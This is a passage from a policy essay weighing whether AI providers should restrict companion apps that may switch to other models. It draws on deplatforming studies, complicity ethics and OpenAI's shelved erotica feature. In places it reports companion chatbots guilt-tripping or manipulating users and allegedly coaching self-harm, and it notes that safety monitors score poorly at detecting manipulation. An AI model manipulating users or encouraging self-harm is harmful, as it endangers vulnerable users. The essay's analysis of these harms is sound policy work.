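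Companion app operators are also more likely to be displaced than the average thief. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that offenders are more likely to switch to other opportunities if they want money and know of some nearby. An operator runs a business and can easily find and connect another model. The people who gave up in the crime studies were often less committed. After street closures and intensive policing in a London red-light area, for example, many of the women left prostitution altogether, having done it only because it was an easy way to earn money. A general social app with a small role-play feature might likewise drop the feature, but an app that sells only role-play can't.

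A provider's restriction could also reduce harm on other models, because an operator might build a filter to satisfy that provider and then leave it on for every model it uses. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children after it left OpenAI, although it says it supported the ban anyway. Nobody has counted how often operators keep such filters on for other models.

### Communities that left Reddit

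Studies of online communities come closer to measuring both how much use moves and what that use is like afterwards. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit forums that moved to their own websites. Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017.

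The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each measure. They fitted one line to the daily figures from before the measure and another to those from after it, then estimated the jump between the lines, a method called regression discontinuity. They left out the 15 days on either side of the measure because the move itself distorted those figures.

Daily posts fell 55% from their earlier average in the Trump community and 73% in the Incel community, and fewer newcomers arrived. The remaining users posted more per person, mainly because casual users had dropped out. The researchers matched 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 Incels by username across the old and new sites. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after the move.

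The content got worse in one of the two communities. The researchers used Google software to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned the groups' usual targets, such as Democrats or feminism. In the Trump community, the share of toxic posts rose 42% from its earlier average, and members used words like "we" and "us" more, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. The Incel community showed no significant change in either measure, although its matched users wrote in a somewhat more hostile way.

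As a rough calculation for the Trump community, multiplying the 45% of posts that remained by the toxicity figure of 1.42 gives 0.64. If harm were proportional to the number of toxic posts, it would have fallen by about a third, even though the whole community had moved somewhere worse. But the toxicity figure covers only posts about certain targets, and a small, angry group may do more damage than its number of posts suggests. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues write that they can't tell whether halving the activity would be worth it if each user became 10% more toxic.

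Other studies of bans report different effects on the people who move. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that users of two banned Reddit forums generally posted less on Voat, the site they moved to. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab.

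The large drop in activity is the result least likely to apply to companion apps. Reddit's users had to find a new website and register, and the new sites no longer got visitors who came across the forums while browsing Reddit. If a companion app changes its model overnight, users open the same app and find the same character, though they may notice that it seems a bit different. Unless the new model is clearly a worse companion, there is little reason to expect use to halve. The rise in toxicity may not carry over either, since it happened among people who were encouraging each other, and a companion app's user is alone with the character.

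### Blocked adult websites

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured displacement in hours, the unit the harm test needs. Twenty-five American states have passed age-check laws for adult websites since 2023, and several prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states. The researchers used individuals' browsing records to see where the time went.

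About half of the time that people had spent on the top adult sites was on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. Of the time spent on the sites that were blocked, 60% continued there through VPNs, 20% moved to the sites that had stayed open, and 20% ended.

The simple test omits operators who evade a provider's rules without leaving, as small erotic apps on ChatGPT did in 2023. Their users remain at a instead of dropping to r. If the 50 affected hours were companion use with the invented harm scores, the new average would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 14, or 8.8. That is lower than 10 only because some use ended, since none of the remaining hours would have become safer.

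The comparison fails here because an operator decides for all its users at once. VPN use shifted gradually because each viewer chose whether to install one. An average from millions of such separate decisions won't predict what one company does, and if its app accounts for half of a provider's companion traffic, m can jump from zero to 50% in a day.

### One provider or several

After Amazon cut off Parler in January 2021, the social network was offline for more than six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites. The data came from people who had agreed to let a research company track their devices.

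The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, relative to the comparison group. The chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. Overall use of fringe sites didn't change significantly. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several such sites at once.

Amazon supplied Parler much as a model provider supplies an app, but Parler's users moved because the whole site was down, whereas an app that loses its model can stay online with another one. The study also counted visits and didn't measure what people read or wrote. Still, it illustrates how little one company may achieve if close substitutes remain available.

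For AI providers, acting together has a drawback that the Parler study doesn't cover. Suppose only one provider restricts companion apps, and half of the use moves to a rival frontier model that is as harmful as the first was before the restriction, at 10 points. Average harm falls from 10 to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10, or 7, and the restriction can't backfire because x equals a.

If the rival adopts the same rule, fewer apps leave because they no longer have an easy alternative, but those that do leave go to models at 14 points. The average for the first provider's users is then 4 + 10m, so acting together is better for them than acting alone only if less than 30% of use migrates. The rival's own companion users may also benefit, which could justify a joint rule even at a higher migration rate. If the models outside the agreement were at 22 points, the 30% threshold for the first provider's users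 would fall to about 17%.

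## Should a provider restrict apps that it expects to lose?

A provider can have good reasons to restrict an app that will leave as a result, even if the app's users end up no safer. It may not want to help with something seriously wrong, or it may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, or hope that other companies will adopt its rule. These reasons easily justify a ban on encouraging suicide or sexualising children. The case for banning adult erotica is weaker, and a provider might do more good by allowing it with conditions, though there is little evidence to support those conditions.

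### "If we don't, someone else will"

Suppose the captain's operator tells its provider it will switch models if the captain can no longer make the woman feel guilty at bedtime. The provider could give in, reasoning that another company would supply a model anyway.

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher Gardner (2007) considers an arms dealer who makes the same excuse. Gardner accepts that if the dealer quit, others might sell just as many weapons. But he holds that the dealer must answer for his own sales, and can cite the ones his competitors would have made only if preventing them was his reason for selling. Someone who sold a warlord faulty rifles to stop him buying working ones could use the excuse, but a dealer who wanted the money couldn't.

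By that standard, a provider can defend supplying the captain if it does so to keep the woman off a worse model, but not if it does so for the operator's money and cites the worse model only when a journalist asks.

Gardner thinks a helper is complicit only if the help contributed to the wrong, even if the wrongdoer might have managed without it. A provider meets this condition because its model generates the captain's lines. Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* (2000) Gardner criticises, looks at whether someone intentionally took part in what a group did, and doesn't require a causal contribution. On his view, a provider that helps an operator make its captain clingier is probably easier to blame than one that only sells access.

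MacAskill is more sympathetic to the excuse in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary to charity. Someone else would have taken the job, so she makes nobody worse off if she causes no more pollution than that person would have. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

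Whether a provider is in Sophie's position depends on the replacement model. If the app would do more harm with that model than with the provider's unrestricted model, keeping the app protects its users from the additional harm. If it would do less, users would be better off if the app left, so the provider can't claim that keeping it protects them.

MacAskill also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons but could take a job at a factory that makes them, and someone more eager will take it if he doesn't. Williams held that George's deepest commitments give him a strong reason to refuse, and MacAskill grants this for the sake of argument. A company may not have commitments of that kind, but its employees do. A researcher who joined a provider to make AI safer may not want to work on making the captain more possessive, even if someone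 else would do it in her place.

Complicity is a reason to refuse service only if the operator is doing something wrong. An operator whose app encourages a suicidal user to die clearly is, but one whose app writes erotica for an adult who asked for it isn't obviously wronging anyone. A provider that bans adult erotica therefore needs another reason.

### The case for keeping the customer

While an app remains a customer, the provider can monitor its traffic, offer it better-trained models and press the operator to change the app's design. The provider can do none of these once the app leaves. An employee could therefore argue in good faith that the provider should tolerate an app it dislikes.

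The benefit of better training depends on which model the operator chooses. In the *CompanionSafe* test, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was almost ten times as likely to behave badly as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a provider that keeps an app as a customer does little to protect the app's users if the app runs on an old, cheap model. Good training also helps less with harms that are specific to relationships. The five safest models in *CompanionSafe* averaged an unsafe rate of 9.5% for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.4% for the other nine categories.

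Monitoring has a similar weakness. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on spotting harmful replies and naming the type of harm. On manipulation, the three scored between 30 and 36 out of 100, on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A provider that used its own models as monitors would probably miss many goodnight messages that guilt-trip the user, and it would never see the app's prices or notifications.

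A provider can influence an app's design only if the operator would lose something by leaving, so it has the least influence over the apps it most expects to lose. In the earlier cost example, an app cut its monthly bill from $454,000 to $91,000 by moving from Claude to a hosted DeepSeek model. Threatening to suspend that app's account would put little pressure on its operator.

The $454,000 is also a reason to doubt the provider's motives. MacAskill worries that Sophie might pick up her colleagues' values and keep her salary, and suggests that she announce her plans publicly or sign a deed legally binding her to give. A provider could similarly publish the violation rate at which it drops a companion app, or give its income from such apps to independent research on dependence. Either step would make it easier to believe that the provider keeps these customers for the sake of the apps' users.

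### Lawsuits and reputation

A court is unlikely to excuse a company just because a competitor would have sold a similar product. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others and that its agreeable, engaging design serves to win users' trust, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026).

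Those cases concern OpenAI's own app. When the captain runs on a rented model, the provider can blame the operator, and the new companion laws put most duties on operators. But these protections may not last. Sam Geisler, a lawyer at a US firm, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the law should treat companion chatbots as products and make companies liable for the foreseeable harm they cause. Under such rules, an injured user might also sue the company that supplied the model.

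A restriction reduces this risk only if the provider enforces it. An unenforced ban on manipulation could even help the other side, because it suggests the provider knew about the danger.

The effect on reputation is harder to predict. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found that people gave a tailor more credit for helping to build a ship when the village had fewer other tailors who could have done the work. If blame works the same way, the public might blame a provider less when an operator could easily replace its model. But the ship was always built, so the experiments tested praise rather than blame. Newspapers are also more likely to write about a famous provider than about the obscure host that would have replaced it.

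Wu and Gerstenberg mention an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. The excuse that someone else will do it evidently makes people feel better about their own part, so a provider has reason to be suspicious when its own sales team uses that excuse.

### OpenAI's erotica feature

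In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, in line with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* notes reports at the time that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

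The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes technical problems with the project. Engineers had to get explicit writing from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When trained on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. OpenAI planned to keep children out by estimating users' ages from their behaviour, but in its own tests the system misclassified about one user in ten.

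OpenAI's advisers feared that an AI erotica feature would lead people to form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the feature fit the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with so little upside. Smaller companies that attract less attention already sold AI erotica, but that didn't persuade these investors that OpenAI might as well sell it too.

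It's unclear which objection mattered most. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania told Axios that he saw the move first as "a pure business decision", like the closure of OpenAI's video app Sora the same week. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

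OpenAI said it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before releasing an adult-content option for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, published in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica in September 2026, reported that the option still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied.

The plan covered ChatGPT, not the API. OpenAI's API policy has no general ban on adult erotica, though its models may refuse to write it. Because the feature never launched, nobody knows whether it would have harmed users or drawn them away from less careful apps. The failure is better evidence of how hard it is to do this well. An operator that fine-tunes an open-weight model on erotic stories will probably get some of the same illegal scenarios, and may have nobody checking for them.

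### Setting a standard

A provider may hope that regulators or rivals will copy its rule. In that case, the objection that someone else will supply the model is weaker, because the rule is meant to change what others supply. A provider that restricts companion apps also has a commercial reason to support a law that imposes the same restriction on its rivals.

Rival providers cooperate on some subjects. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together commissioned guidance on what developers should do when someone tells an AI system about child sexual exploitation. Hardly anyone disagrees about that subject, but the providers' policies on adult erotica still differ widely, and none of them has a detailed rule on retention tactics that the others could copy.

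There is little evidence that a provider's rule for companion apps has led to a law. Anthropic's ban on manipulative techniques resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, but Anthropic may well have taken the wording from the law.

### Four ways to handle these apps

| Option | Apps it would keep | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Apps that can do without the banned content, or send it to another model | Adults lose something they want, and apps that sell it leave | AI Dungeon kept ChatGPT for milder stories only |
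| Access under conditions | Apps that can afford the checks and don't depend on manipulative features | Reviews for the provider; lost users and income for the operator | Poor results for age prediction; no trial of the whole package |
| Notice before enforcement | Apps that would comply but need time | Harm continues during the notice period | Only anecdotes |
| Open safety tools | None directly, since they mainly help apps that have left | Computing and staff time for the operator | Weak results on relationship harms |

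A flat ban is the easiest of these to write and enforce. A reviewer can recognise a sex scene without knowing the user's age or seeing the rest of the app.

Cristina López G., a former analyst at the research company Graphika, doubts that bans achieve much. "You can't legislate demand out of people's habits," she told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. She also described users teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards. She was talking about harmful chatbots in general, but a provider's ban also leaves the demand in place. OpenCharacter, which found its first users in Character.AI's online communities, has grown to 100,000 users, according to its developer.

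But Character.AI has millions of users, and the Bureau doesn't report how many of the people Character.AI turned away stopped using companion apps. Total harm can also fall even if demand persists, as long as the share of use that migrates stays below the break-even share.

### Access under conditions

A provider could allow erotic role-play if the operator checked ages, handled crises properly and gave up manipulative features. Unlike a flat ban, this would offer the operator something in return for meeting these conditions.

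Age checks are the weakest part. OpenAI's error rate would cause problems even for an app with few minors. If 5,000 of an app's 100,000 users were minors and the system misjudged one in ten minors and one in ten adults, it would let 500 minors into the adult version and lock out 9,500 adults. Those adults would have to prove their age another way or leave.

A later test of ChatGPT went worse. The nonprofit Common Sense Media registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts with signs that the user was a teenager, such as mentions of homework or puberty, or a statement that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but never switched the accounts to its teen mode, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. The system also considers an account's age and usage patterns, so a week may have been too short for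 it to identify a teenager. Still, a companion app with one developer is unlikely to do better by guessing users' ages, so it would need identity checks, which may drive users away.

Crisis handling is easier to verify. A provider can open an ordinary account on the app, simulate a user in a suicidal crisis and count how often the app refers that user to help, as the researchers from Singapore and FAR.AI did with Replika and Character.AI. It could repeat the test after each major update. Geisler would also require session limits, reminders to take a break and replies that bring the user back to reality.

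A provider could base its limits on manipulative design on a list from the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, of features it wants regulators to ban because they make money from dependence, such as scarcity tactics and paid "relationship upgrades". The provider's staff would have to use the app as paying customers to check that the operator had removed them. This condition would also cost operators the most. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that all the incentives favour designs that keep people on an app longer. Apps that earn most from such designs would probably leave first.

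Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded a children's digital rights charity, wants a law requiring chatbots to meet safety rules before anybody can use them, "just like toys, cars, food and medicines". A provider could set a similar requirement for its customers by reviewing companion apps before launch, as OpenAI once did. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks, so a month's review would have more than doubled his time to launch, and he could have avoided it by choosing another model. A law would be harder to avoid, which is the main advantage of Kidron's proposal over a provider's rule.

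For an app that will probably leave, a provider should favour conditions that the operator builds into its own software. An age check or crisis filter on the operator's servers will remain after the operator changes models, unless somebody removes it, whereas the app will lose the refusals that the provider trained into its own model.

### Notice before enforcement

Latitude had very little time to build a filter for AI Dungeon in 2021, and the rollout went badly. With a longer deadline, it could have tested the filter and warned its players. Even then, Latitude might not have stayed on OpenAI's models, since the two companies also disagreed about privacy.

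The drawback of giving notice is that the old behaviour continues in the meantime. Using the invented harm scores from earlier, suppose that if the provider enforced its rule at once, half of the affected use would move to a model at 14 points per hour and the rest would drop to 4. Average harm over the first year would be 9 points per hour. With three months' notice, harm stays at 10 for those months. If half of the use still leaves afterwards, the year's average is 9.25, slightly worse than with no notice. If more operators comply because they have extra time, so that only 40% of the use leaves, the average falls to 8.5.

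Three months' notice makes sense for a new rule on notifications or role-play between adults. The same delay would be indefensible for sexual content involving children, which a provider should stop the day it finds any. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their latest policies several weeks before the effective dates, but no study has compared how many apps stay when they get notice with how many stay when they don't.

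### Tools that still work after a move

A provider can also give operators safety tools that don't depend on its own models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model that checks text against a policy the operator writes. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. An operator could write the rule "the companion must not make the user feel guilty for leaving" and send it to the model with the companion's next reply. The model would return a verdict and its reasoning, and the operator's software would decide whether to block the reply.

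Writing good rules is difficult, so OpenAI published a set for teenagers in March 2026. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) covers six subjects: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. The rules are written as prompts, so they also work with other companies' reasoning models. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't include all of its internal safeguards.

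None of the six policies is specifically about suicide or emotional dependence, two of the main dangers of companion apps. The organisation everyone.AI, which advised OpenAI, has since written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. The operator still has to know which users are teenagers, because applying the rule on romantic role-play to everyone would take away adult customers' AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

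Running the tool also costs money. If it handled messages as fast as the 14-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example, checking every reply would take two servers and add about $29,000 a month, nearly a third of what that app would pay for the DeepSeek model. The real cost could be higher because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before classifying a reply.

The best independent evidence on its quality is discouraging. It was the strongest general guard model in *CompanionSafe*, but it scored zero on manipulation. Even with the paper's own companion policy, it correctly labelled only 59.6% of 857 test examples as safe or unsafe. About 62% of the examples were unsafe, so flagging all of them would have been slightly more accurate. That policy covered all 13 types of harm. A narrower one might work better, but nobody has published a test of OpenAI's teen rules on companion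 chats.

OpenAI released the teen rules while it faced lawsuits over young people's deaths, as The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* pointed out. The lawsuits may have influenced the timing, but the rules are no less useful to an operator that wants them. They will help most with apps that left to save money, because an operator that left to avoid a filter is unlikely to install one.

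Some free tools still leave the provider in control. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, which vetted organisations can use through its API. Kumari reports that in OpenAI's early tests, it reduced the number of images people had to review by 48% and found about as many abusive ones as the existing system. An app could keep using such a classifier after moving its chats to another model. But OpenAI decides who gets access, and a one-man site where users upload intimate photos may struggle to pass the vetting.
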